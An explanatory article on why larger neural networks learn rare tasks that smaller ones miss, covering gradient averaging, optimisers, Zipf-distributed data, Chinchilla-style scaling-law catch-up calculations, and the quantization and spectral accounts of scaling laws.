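# Why larger neural networks learn rare tasks that smaller ones miss

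## Rare tasks, model size and the question to be explained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training runs examples through the function and adjusts those values to reduce its errors. Larger networks generally make fewer errors than smaller ones trained on the same examples, but the improvement is uneven. Size often makes little difference to whether a network learns a common task, but a larger network may learn a rare task on which a smaller one does little better than guessing. Researchers have several partial explanations and disagree about how much of the difference each one explains.

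In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models of five sizes on the same text. (A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one.) They added an invented task to the text, which was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering. When the task appeared once in about 4.2 million tokens, the smaller models improved on it for a while and then stalled, each at its own level, while the larger ones kept improving. When it appeared ten to a hundred times as often, models that predicted ordinary text equally well were also about equally good at the added task, regardless of their size.

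### What training does to a network

The adjustable values are the network's parameters, and model size is the number of parameters. Width is the number of values that one layer passes to the next. In the experiment above, the smallest model had about 7 million parameters and a width of 64, and the largest had 4.7 billion and a width of 4,096. The number of parameters grows much faster than width because most parameters are in grids that connect every value in one layer to every value in another.

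Loss is the error score that training is designed to lower. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples and works out, for every parameter, how the batch's average loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. A gradient update then moves every parameter a little way downhill:

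new value = old value − step size × average gradient over the batch

Each update uses the average gradient over a batch, so if 99% of the batch belongs to a common task and 1% to a rare one, the update is 0.99 times the common task's gradient plus 0.01 times the rare task's. At one example per batch, the planted task supplied a single example to an average over about 4.2 million predictions. Common examples therefore determine the direction of the updates early in training. Their influence shrinks as the network learns to predict them well, because their gradients then fall close to zero.

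Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work through a deliberately oversimplified version. Give each class of example (for a language model, each possible next token) one parameter of its own, starting at some distance from its best value. With step size α and class frequency π, the fraction of that distance left after t updates is

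(1 − απ)^t

With α set to 1, a class that makes up a tenth of the data halves the distance to its target in about 7 updates, while one that makes up a thousandth needs about 693. Larger steps would not solve this, because a step big enough to speed up the rare class would make the most common class overshoot its target and make training unstable.

Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adam helps models learn rare classes much better. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the least frequent tokens, while Adam made progress on all of them. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports a further gain for rare classes from a newer optimiser, Muon. Because the optimiser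 matters as well as size, a fair comparison between sizes has to use the same one.

Adam's help is limited in a real network because tasks share parameters, whereas each class in the toy problem has its own. When a common task and a rare one have opposite gradients on a shared parameter, Adam rescales the weighted sum of the two. If the gradients are equally large and the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the sum still has the same sign as the common task's gradient.

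### How rare is rare?

Task frequency is the share of the training data that belongs to a task, and its value depends on the unit used to count the data. The planted task appeared about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ times per token. Each batch had 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, so the same task appeared about once per thousand passages.

Words give the easiest picture of uneven frequency, because anyone can count them. In English, 0.3% of distinct words make up half of all the words in running text, according to figures in *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*. Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf, describes the pattern: the word of rank r in order of frequency has a share roughly proportional to 1/r. In a slightly more general form,

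share of rank r = r^(−a) / H

where a is an exponent close to 1 and H is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, give exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 for two standard collections of text. For a vocabulary of 50,257 items, which is the size they list for the larger collection, the formula gives these shares:

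| Rank | Share of tokens, exponent 1 | About once in | Share of tokens, exponent 0.944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 11 tokens | 6.5% |
| 10 | 0.88% | 114 tokens | 0.74% |
| 100 | 0.088% | 1,140 tokens | 0.084% |
| 1,000 | 0.0088% | 11,400 tokens | 0.0095% |

Zipf's law is an example of a power law, a relation of the form y = c × x^(−a). Multiplying x by ten, anywhere on the scale, divides y by the same factor, which is 10 for an exponent of 1 and about 8.8 for an exponent of 0.944. This decline is slow compared with a distribution in which each item is half as common as the one before it. The twentieth item accounts for one example in 228 under Zipf's law, but would account for only about one in a million if the frequency halved with each item.

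Because the decline is so slow, the rare items add up. At exponent 1, words beyond rank 1,000 make up about a third of all tokens, even though each appears less than once in 11,000 tokens. In heavy-tailed distributions like this one, a few items are common and very many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. A network that predicted only the 1,000 most common words well would still do badly on about a third of the text.

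The planted task was rarer than any of these words. Under the same idealised law, even the rarest item in the vocabulary would appear about seven times in a batch of 4.2 million tokens.

A task here is a kind of prediction that needs its own knowledge or computation, such as comparing two numbers or recalling a fact. Tasks are harder to count than words because the same task can be worded in many ways, which is why Huang and colleagues planted an artificial one. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that task frequencies also follow a power law. Word counts make this plausible but don't establish it.

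### Three ways to fail at addition

Suppose a small language model can't add two ten-digit numbers, but a larger one trained on the same text can. At least three things could have gone wrong in the small model.

**It cannot represent the solution.** This would mean that no setting of its parameters adds correctly, which is easy to rule out for addition alone. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer (the standard design for language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. By April 2026 the smallest entry with values set by hand had 10 parameters. That count excludes fixed position codes, so it slightly understates the entry's size, but even the smallest model of Huang and colleagues is hundreds of thousands of times bigger. The smallest entry whose values came from training had 62 parameters, so a solution can exist at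 sizes well below any at which training has found one. However, these entries only do addition, and a network large enough for that may still be too small to represent everything else in its training text as well.

**It learns too slowly.** Perhaps the small model was still learning the task when training stopped. If one example in 10,000 is a sum and the toy formula has a step size of 1, about 90% of the original distance remains after 1,000 updates, and less than 1% remains after 50,000. If this explanation is right, the small model only needs more training, and the larger model's only advantage is that it learns the task sooner.

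**The small model never learns to add from this mixture, however long it trains.** It might learn if it trained on sums alone, or on text with many more sums in it. Each sum nudges the parameters towards addition, but training on thousands of other examples then pushes them back, or uses the same neurons for something that lowers the average loss by more. More text of the same composition doesn't help, because everything else increases in proportion to the sums.

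These failures can look alike because, as Enoch and Dohmatob warn, similar learning curves can come from too few observations, a restricted representation or incomplete optimisation. Telling them apart requires experiments. Setting the parameters by hand, or training on the task alone, shows whether a network of that size can represent the solution. Training for much longer tests whether the network is just learning slowly. Changing the mixture of tasks while keeping the network size fixed shows whether the other tasks are causing the failure.

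The small models' stalled curves in the planted-task experiment are weaker evidence than they seem that training never settles, because a plateau can end with more training. In an artificial problem made of many subtasks, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each one. An observer who stopped during the plateau would have concluded that the network wouldn't learn the subtask. Huang and colleagues regard limits on what a network can represent, differences in how efficiently it uses data, and the dynamics of training on a mixture as complementary explanations. Their own account concerns the dynamics.

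### Memorising and generalising

"Learning to add" can also mean either memorising or generalising. A network that memorises stores the answers to the sums in its training text and reproduces them when those sums recur, which lowers the training loss. If it generalises, its parameters come to carry out something like column addition, which also works on sums that were never in the training text. Only generalising is of much use for ten-digit numbers, since there are about 10²⁰ possible pairs and no network could store them all.

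The standard way to tell the two apart is to test on examples kept out of training. Papailiopoulos's contest scores entries on 10,000 held-out pairs. Huang and colleagues had 10,000 possible pairs for their comparison task, and they trained on half and tested on the other half. Guessing between two possible answers gets about 50%, so a model with a low training loss and a test accuracy near 50% has memorized its examples without finding a rule. The larger models also did better on the held-out pairs, so their advantage on rare tasks does not come only from memorizing more answers.

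Some tasks have no rule for a network to find. For example, a network cannot infer a person's birthplace from their name, so it can learn such facts only by storing them.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

One claim is that larger models learn rarer tasks. It is about which tasks a network of a given size learns from a given training mixture, and researchers can test it directly by adding a task to the mixture at a known frequency.

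The other claim is that heavy-tailed data cause scaling laws. A scaling law here is the observed pattern that a network's average loss falls smoothly as the network grows, following a power law.

Michaud and colleagues connect the two claims. If networks learn skills in order of frequency, larger networks learn rarer skills, and the frequencies follow a power law, then the average loss will also follow a power law. Because of this connection, evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for both.

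But larger networks can learn rarer tasks even when the distribution of task frequencies has no heavy tail. Huang and colleagues simulated a mixture of two tasks, which made up 90% and 10% of the examples. A network with one neuron used it for the common task, while a network with two neurons used one for each task.

Scaling laws also appear without heavy-tailed data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict random walks on a randomly wired network of about 8,000 points, where every point came up about equally often. The loss still fell as a power law in model size. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) constructs theoretical examples in which loss follows a power law over training time even though the data do not, as well as examples in which power-law data fail to produce such a loss curve.

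None of this settles what happens in real language models, whose training text is heavy-tailed. Enoch and Dohmatob derive the effect of width on loss from Zipf's law in a simple word-pair model, and their predicted curves closely match measurements on real text. They suggest that heavy tails may explain scaling with both capacity and training time. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, call the data-based explanation the mainstream view and argue against it. In their account, general features of the networks determine how steeply loss falls, and the frequencies in the data mostly affect the height of the curve. If they are right, the second claim fails to explain the curve's shape, but the first could still hold, because networks could still learn tasks in rough order of frequency while something else determined the slope.

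## Can more training make up for a smaller model?

More training can make up for a smaller model up to a point. Developers often train small models for unusually long because a small model is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But the standard formula for a language model's loss implies that a model can be so small that no amount of data would let it match a larger one. Huang and colleagues use this formula to motivate their account of rare tasks.

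### A floor for every model size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the cost of having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the cost of stopping after D tokens. A, B, α and β are positive numbers chosen to match the measured losses. (This α is an exponent and has nothing to do with the step size in the earlier toy formula.) Everything above L₀ is excess loss.

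More data shrinks only the last term. Even with unlimited data, the excess loss would fall only to A/N^α, so the lowest loss a model can reach depends on its size.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of these runs and got L₀ = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.29 trillion tokens has an excess loss of 0.159, of which 0.082 comes from its limited size and 0.077 from its limited data. More data can't reduce the part that comes from size, which is 0.143 for a model with 14 billion parameters and 0.182 for one with 7 billion. With enough data, the 14-billion-parameter model would therefore reach a lower loss than the 70-billion-parameter model, but the 7-billion-parameter model would not, however much data it was trained on.

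Huang and colleagues call loss "learnable via data scaling" if the smaller model could also remove it given more data. They call the difference that would remain even with infinite data "learnable via model scaling", and this is the part they set out to explain.

### How much smaller is too small?

Whether more training can make up for a smaller model depends on how long the larger model trained. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model trains on fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training uses the N and D that give the lowest loss for the budget.

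At that optimum, trading a little data for a little more size makes no difference. If N rises by 1%, D has to fall by about 1%. The rise in N lowers A/N^α by about α% of its value, and the fall in D raises B/D^β by about β% of its value. The two changes cancel when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The data term is therefore α/β times the size term, and the total excess loss is

(1 + α/β) × A/N^α

Unlimited data would remove the data term, leaving an excess loss of A/N^α. The excess loss of a compute-optimal model falls at the same rate as N grows, so the ratio between the two is the same at every model size. When α and β are about equal, the compute-optimal model has about twice the excess loss of a model of the same size with unlimited data.

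A smaller model with N_s parameters can overtake a compute-optimal model with N_l parameters only if its floor is below the larger model's excess loss:

A/N_s^α < (1 + α/β) × A/N_l^α

Rearranging gives

N_l/N_s < (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

With the refitted exponents, the right-hand side is 1.951^2.875, or about 6.8, so only models up to about 6.8 times smaller can catch up.

Catching up requires a very large amount of extra training well before it becomes impossible. The table shows how much data the smaller model would need, as a multiple of the larger model's data, under the refitted exponents and under Hoffmann and colleagues' original ones.

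| Larger model is bigger by | α = 0.348, β = 0.366 | α = 0.339, β = 0.285 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 times the data | 2.4 times the data |
| 4 times | 18 times | 12 times |
| 6 times | about 700 times | 70 times |
| 8 times | never catches up | about 1,000 times |
| 12 times | never catches up | never catches up |

For the 70-billion-parameter model above, 700 times the data is about 900 trillion tokens.

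These thresholds assume that the larger model is compute-optimal, but real models have sometimes been far from it. Gopher, a model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Under the refitted formula, Gopher's excess loss was about 0.182, so even a model forty times smaller could roughly match it with unlimited data. If the larger model also had unlimited data, no smaller model could match it.

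### Which exponents?

Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument, which doesn't work as they state it. Citing Hoffmann and colleagues, they give α ≈ 0.46 and β ≈ 0.51, then write that loss falls with model size as N^(−0.34) under compute-optimal training and faster, as N^(−0.46), with unlimited data. They attribute the smaller model's permanent shortfall to the difference between these two exponents. But in the formula they start from, the exponent is α in both cases.

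Huang and colleagues appear to have used the wrong numbers from Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. There, 0.46 is the exponent for how the best model size grows with the compute budget, and 0.51 matches one of the paper's estimates of the exponent for the best amount of data. The exponents for loss are 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, so the 0.34 that Huang and colleagues treat as a separate quantity is α itself.

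With the original exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the catch-up factor is about 10. Besiroglu and colleagues give two reasons to distrust those exponents. First, the original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also biased the formula's predictions. Second, the original fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave about 20, the ratio they used for Chinchilla. The refit also gives about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues read their data off the coloured dots in a published graph, which adds some noise, but moving either refitted exponent by its standard error of 0.02 only changes the refit's catch-up factor from 6.8 to between about 6.3 and 7.4.

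The conclusion still holds after the correction, with a threshold of about 7 instead of 10. It follows from the constant 1 + α/β, not from a difference between the exponents. It is also less informative than it looks, because any positive α and β give a finite catch-up factor. If the formula contains a term that more data cannot reduce, some models will be too small to catch up. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the losses of real models contain such a term.

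### Does the floor exist?

Nobody can train on unlimited data, so the floor is an extrapolation. Huang and colleagues therefore call their argument phenomenological, since a power law that fits the measured range may not hold beyond it.

The formula also does badly for small models with very long training. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two large sets of training runs, and its errors grew to several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. When fitted to shorter runs and used to predict longer ones, it missed by an average of 2.0% on one set and 1.4% on the other. A 2% error on a loss of about 2 is 0.04, which is larger than the 7-billion-parameter model's permanent shortfall in the worked example (0.182 − 0.159, or about 0.023). The formula is therefore too inaccurate to establish that a model ten times smaller can never catch up. For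 a model a hundred times smaller, the predicted shortfall is about 0.245, so errors of 2% matter much less.

Videau and colleagues propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L(N, D) = L₀ + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This cut the average error on longer runs by more than half. The new formula still has a floor for each model size. In the catch-up comparison, k applies to both sides and cancels out, so the expression for the factor stays the same. Its value may change, though, because refitting changes α and β.

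Barkeshli and colleagues object to using one formula for all model sizes. Using the same 240 runs, they fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each size, which cut the mean squared error to about a sixth of the single formula's. They acknowledge that much of this improvement is unsurprising, because separate curves have many more adjustable numbers. But β also varied between about 0.3 and 0.6 across model sizes. If that variation is real, there is no single catch-up factor. With α at 0.35, the factor is about 9 when β is 0.3 and just under 4 when β is 0.6. Fitting the single formula to their own small language models gives a factor of about 4.5. Each of the separate curves also levels off at its own floor, so this criticism affects the size of the threshold more than its existence.

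Even if the floor is real, the formula doesn't explain it, because two different causes would produce the same curve. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret A/N^α as the shortfall of the best possible transformer of size N, which would make the floor a limit on what the network can represent. Huang and colleagues instead attribute it to the dynamics of training on a mixture.

Researchers also can't tell from total loss which tasks a model is missing. If the planted comparison task appears once in 4.2 million tokens, a model that guesses between the two answers has a loss of 0.69 on each example, which adds only about 0.00000016 to its average loss per token. Well over 100,000 such failures would be needed to produce the shortfall of 0.023, and slightly worse predictions on ordinary words would also produce it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) warned in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language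 Models* that a smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Researchers have to measure the loss on a rare task separately to find out whether a model has learned it.

### Size as speed

A rival explanation is that larger networks mainly learn faster. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the larger ones reached any given loss after fewer steps and fewer tokens, a property called sample efficiency. They concluded that developers should use most of any additional compute to make models larger, and stop training early, when the loss is still about 10% above its eventual level. Hoffmann and colleagues later overturned the advice on allocating compute when they found that data should grow as fast as model size.

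A larger model can learn faster and also end up with a lower loss, so sample efficiency alone does not imply that small models eventually catch up. Kaplan and colleagues also used a formula with a loss floor for each model size, and their exponents give a catch-up factor of about 3.5.

In one of the sets of runs that Videau and colleagues examined, the gap in total loss between small and large models mostly widened as the amount of data grew. They estimated that a model ten times larger gained about 17% more from each additional token. If small models were only learning the same things more slowly, extra data would eventually help them more than it helped large models, because they would have more left to learn, and the gap would narrow. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the gap stays constant because the data term is the same for every model size. The widening gap counts against the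 idea that small models only need more data to catch up, at least for total loss and within the range of those runs. A rare task contributes so little to total loss that it could still behave differently.

Larger networks can also learn faster through a known mechanism. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied a problem in which a few switches out of many control a light. Flipping any one of the relevant switches always changes the light, and the others do nothing. The network sees random switch settings along with the state of the light, and has to work out which switches matter. This is hard because seeing only some of the relevant switches gives no clue about the light. If 4 of 50 switches matter, there are 230,300 possible sets. Edelman and colleagues proved that training by gradients can fail when the number of parameters, steps and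 examples, multiplied together, is too small compared with the number of possible sets. Having more of one can make up for having less of another.

A wider layer is more likely to contain a neuron that starts out with the right connections. If each neuron is initially connected to 10 of the 50 switches at random, about one neuron in 1,100 will be connected to all four that matter. The chance that a layer contains such a lucky neuron is 9% with 100 neurons, 60% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. The lucky neuron has far fewer irrelevant switches to rule out. Leaving constants aside, it needs about 10³ = 1,000 examples, while a neuron connected to all 50 switches needs about 50³ = 125,000. Edelman and colleagues call the lucky neurons lottery tickets, borrowing a term that Frankle and Carbin introduced in 2018 for small parts of a large random network that happen to be well placed to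 learn a task.

Edelman and colleagues tested this with about 200,000 training runs, using widths from 10 to 100,000 and training sets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. Width also almost always helped on 16 real tabular datasets, including with only a fraction of the examples.

When a task is rare, a network that only needs more examples could easily look as if it will never learn. Suppose the task appears once in 4.2 million tokens, and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn it with a lucky neuron or 125,000 without one. Those examples would take about 4 billion and 525 billion tokens of training, respectively. After 200 billion tokens, a network with a lucky neuron would have learned the task, while one without would still perform at chance.

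But a narrow network can also solve the switch problem. Edelman and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Barak and colleagues in which the necessary width depends only on how many switches matter, not on how many there are in total. The narrow network needs many more fresh examples, on the order of 50⁴, or about 6 million, so width only speeds up learning here. The experiment shows that luck can make wide networks learn faster. But it has just one task, so nothing else competes for the neurons, and it cannot show whether a small network would learn a rare task from a mixture if it had enough time.

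### Telling slow learning from a lasting limit

A fair test of whether longer training can make up for a smaller model needs a separate run for each training length, with a step-size schedule to match. A single long run can mislead. Developers usually shrink the step size as a run goes on, so a model may stop improving only because its updates have become tiny. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that a schedule more than about 25% longer than the run clearly worsened the final loss.

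A sharper test changes how often the task appears while keeping the total number of its examples fixed. In the earlier toy formula, with a step size of 1, the distance left to the target is (1 − π)^t, which for a rare task is close to e^(−πt). It therefore depends only on frequency times training time, which is the number of examples seen. So if a small model is merely slow, it should do about equally well whether the task appears once in 100 passages or once in 1,000, provided the second run is ten times as long. If other tasks are crowding out the rare one, the longer run should do worse, and below some frequency further training should stop helping.

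Researchers could also train the small model on a mixture rich in the rare task until it succeeded, and then return it to the ordinary mixture. If the model had only been slow to find the solution, it should keep it, since the occasional examples still reinforce it. If the frequent tasks need the same neurons, performance should fall back towards the level the model reached when trained from scratch on the ordinary mixture.

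Huang and colleagues extended training of their toy networks from 100,000 steps to as many as a million and saw no further gain. They did not test language models trained far beyond the compute-optimal length, where it would be easiest to tell whether smaller models learn rare tasks slowly or never learn them.

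## Heavy-tailed data and the order in which skills are learned

The standard loss formula gives a minimum loss for every model size but doesn't explain it. Michaud and colleagues suggest an explanation in their quantization model. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. In this model, networks learn the most frequently used skills first until they run out of capacity, and the minimum loss comes from the skills they couldn't learn.

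### From skill frequencies to a scaling law

Suppose that a randomly chosen prediction needs skill number k with probability

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A prediction has loss b if the network lacks the skill it needs, and a smaller loss a if the network has it. A network with the first n skills therefore has an excess loss of

(b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

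Apart from the constant ζ, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) to the right of n, which is n^(−α)/α. Excess loss is therefore proportional to n^(−α).

If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C skills, and its excess loss is proportional to N^(−α).

Suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the network learns every skill for which this number is at least τ. The number of such skills grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). This exponent is smaller than α because ten times the data only reaches skills ten times rarer, while a network ten times larger has room for ten times as many skills, which extends its reach to skills more than ten times rarer.

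Michaud and colleagues measured a size exponent of α = 0.083 in a family of language models. At this exponent, a network ten times larger learns skills about 12 times rarer (10^1.083), but its excess loss is only 17% lower. Halving the excess loss takes a network about 4,200 times larger (2^(1/0.083)). Progress is this slow because rare skills together account for a large share of predictions. A network with the million most common skills would still lack the skill needed for about 30% of predictions, although the millionth skill is needed only once in 40 million.

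The data half of the argument is older. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that only memorises. Each item has a fixed label, and the learner gets an item right if it has seen it before. After D examples, its chance of error on the next one is

p_1(1 − p_1)^D + p_2(1 − p_2)^D + …

Each term is the chance that the next item is item k, multiplied by the chance that item k is absent from all D examples. When the frequencies follow the power law above, the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), as in the quantization model.

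Hutter also analyzed data without a heavy tail. If there are ten equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If each item is a fixed fraction as common as the one before it, the error still falls as a power law, but with an exponent of 1, far steeper than most measured curves for neural networks. In his model, a power-law learning curve is therefore weak evidence for heavy-tailed data, and a small exponent is better evidence. His learner has unlimited memory, so the model does not cover the effect of model size.

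### Five hundred switch problems

To test their model, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset from 500 versions of the switch problem. In each version, a different set of 3 switches out of 100 controls the light, and separate inputs indicate which version applies. The frequencies of the versions followed a power law with α = 0.4. The most common version made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000, or roughly one example in each batch of 20,000.

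They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps. The average loss fell as a power law in model size, training time and amount of data. Networks above a rough threshold size learned a given version and smaller ones didn't, and rarer versions generally needed larger networks. The order in which networks learned the versions was less regular when they varied width than when they varied the amount of data. They suggest that a network's random starting values influence which versions it learns. The runs with varying amounts of data all used the same random seed, which would have hidden this effect.

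These runs are good evidence that larger networks learn rarer tasks when the tasks are equally hard and have nothing in common. They are weaker evidence that heavy tails explain scaling in general, because the experimenters built the power law into the data.

### Looking for skills in a language model

Real text doesn't come with a list of skills, so testing the model on it is much harder. Michaud and colleagues used seven language models from the Pythia family, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. These had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers. The size exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit to the six smallest. The largest was off the curve, and they left it out.

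If α is 0.083, a log-log plot of skill frequency against rank should have a slope of −1.08. To estimate the frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped the predictions by their gradients. Two predictions that rely on the same part of a network should call for similar changes to its parameters. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which each token continued a numerical sequence. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope of group size against rank was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with −1.08.

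It would also be consistent with quite different values. The exponent of 0.083 describes the fall of the mean loss itself, while the theory is about excess loss, which falls more steeply. Its size exponent in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit is 0.348, and the measured slope fits that about as well:

| | α = 0.083 | α = 0.348 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted slope (measured: −1.24) | −1.08 | −1.35 |
| Skills reached with ten times the size | 12 times rarer | 22 times rarer |
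| Fall in excess loss with ten times the size | 17% | 55% |
| Size needed to halve the excess loss | about 4,200 times | about 7 times |

Another weakness is that the measurement used only tokens that a model with 19 million parameters already predicted well, so the groups represent skills that even the smallest model had. The theory requires the power law to continue through the rarer skills that only larger models learn, which the measurement didn't cover. The lowest-ranked groups were also tiny. With 10,000 tokens in total, the thousandth largest group can't have more than ten.

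### The same sum without separate skills

The power law doesn't depend on skills that a network learns whole. The same sum appears in an account based on how data vary.

Two neighbouring pixels might each have a variance of 1 across a set of images and a covariance of 0.9, where covariance is the average product of their deviations from their means. The pixels then usually brighten and darken together, so almost all of the variation is in their shared brightness and very little is in the difference between them. These two directions are the modes of the data, and the covariance between them is zero. The variance along each mode is its eigenvalue, here 1.9 for the shared brightness and 0.1 for the difference. A model that kept only the first mode would lose 0.1 of the total variance of 2, or 5%.

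Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, computed the modes of real data. They used a standard set of small colour images, with 3,072 numbers per image, and Wikipedia text that a language model had converted into 768 numbers per token. From about the tenth mode onwards, the eigenvalues in both datasets roughly followed

variance of mode i ∝ i^(−(1+α))

until they dropped off sharply near the end. There was no gap after which the remaining modes were negligible.

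If the right answer depends equally on every mode, a model that keeps the N modes with the most variance has a squared error equal to the total variance of the modes it drops. That total is proportional to N^(−α), by the same arithmetic as for skills. Enoch and Dohmatob credit Bahri and colleagues' *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* with linking scaling exponents to this kind of spectrum earlier.

In this account, a small model loses the low-variance modes, which are not necessarily rare tasks. A feature that appears with strength s in a fraction p of the examples, and is absent from the rest, has a variance of p(1 − p)s². A feature that appears in one of every 1,000 examples with strength 10 therefore has about the same variance, 0.1, as one that appears in half of the examples with strength 0.63. A small model might keep a rare but strong feature and drop a common but faint one.

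The two accounts also predict different data exponents. In Maloney and colleagues' model, the number of useful features is limited by the number of features in the network or the number of training examples, whichever is smaller, so size and data have the same exponent, α. In the quantization model, a size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gave a data exponent of 0.366, which is much closer to the spectral prediction of 0.348. But Maloney and colleagues analysed a simple regression on fixed random features, whereas real networks learn their features. They suspect that feature learning isn't essential to scaling laws, but their model can't test this.

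For words, frequency and variance coincide. Suppose that each word in the vocabulary has its own input, which is 1 when the word occurs and 0 otherwise. Each word is then its own mode, and its variance, measured around zero, is simply its frequency. Enoch and Dohmatob used this set-up in their word-pair model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Every word gets a random code of N numbers, where N is the width, and the model finds the best predictions it can make from those codes. It captures a share

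p / (p + ν)

of what there is to learn about a word with frequency p. The cut-off ν is the value at which these shares, added up over all words, come to N. A word with frequency ν is half captured, while the model misses about 9% of what there is to learn about a word ten times as common and 91% for a word ten times as rare. Widening the codes lowers the cut-off. More training can't do this, because the model already makes the best use of its codes, so here the limit is in what the network can represent.

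Whether the loss follows a power law in width depends on the Zipf exponent a. If a is above 1, the loss due to limited width N falls as N^(−(a−1)). If a is 1, this loss is roughly proportional to log(d/N)/log(d), where d is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this ratio is 0.64 at width 50, 0.43 at width 500 and 0.21 at width 5,000. Each tenfold increase in width lowers the loss by the same amount, whereas under a power law it would lower the loss by the same proportion. If a is below 1, a width that is a tiny fraction of the vocabulary size reduces the loss even less.

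Real text has an exponent of about 0.94, which is below 1. So in this model, wider networks capture rarer words, but real word frequencies don't produce a power law in width. Enoch and Dohmatob still consider exponents of 1 or below a better match to the curves that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models, though they tested their formulas only on the word-pair model. The result doesn't refute the quantization model, because skills could have a steeper distribution than words. But skill frequencies haven't been measured, and Zipf's law for words can't substitute for that measurement.

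### How sudden learning adds up to a smooth curve

If networks pick up each skill suddenly, the smoothness of the total loss needs explaining. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple case in which the product of two parameters, one for each layer, represents how well a network has learned a skill. The gradient on each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so both grow slowly while they are small and speed each other up as they grow. They level off once the network has learned the skill. Plotted over training, the network's progress on the skill is an S-shaped curve with a long flat start.

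Each skill is learned at a speed proportional to its frequency, so skill k emerges after a time proportional to 1/p_k, or k^(α+1). With α = 0.6, the second skill takes three times as long as the first, so the loss shows two separate drops. The 101st takes only 1.6% longer than the 100th. By then, many skills are partway through their S-curves at once, and each has only a small effect on the total loss, so the drops merge into a smooth decline.

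Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this effect in a network that learned 64 simple switch problems with different frequencies. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task.

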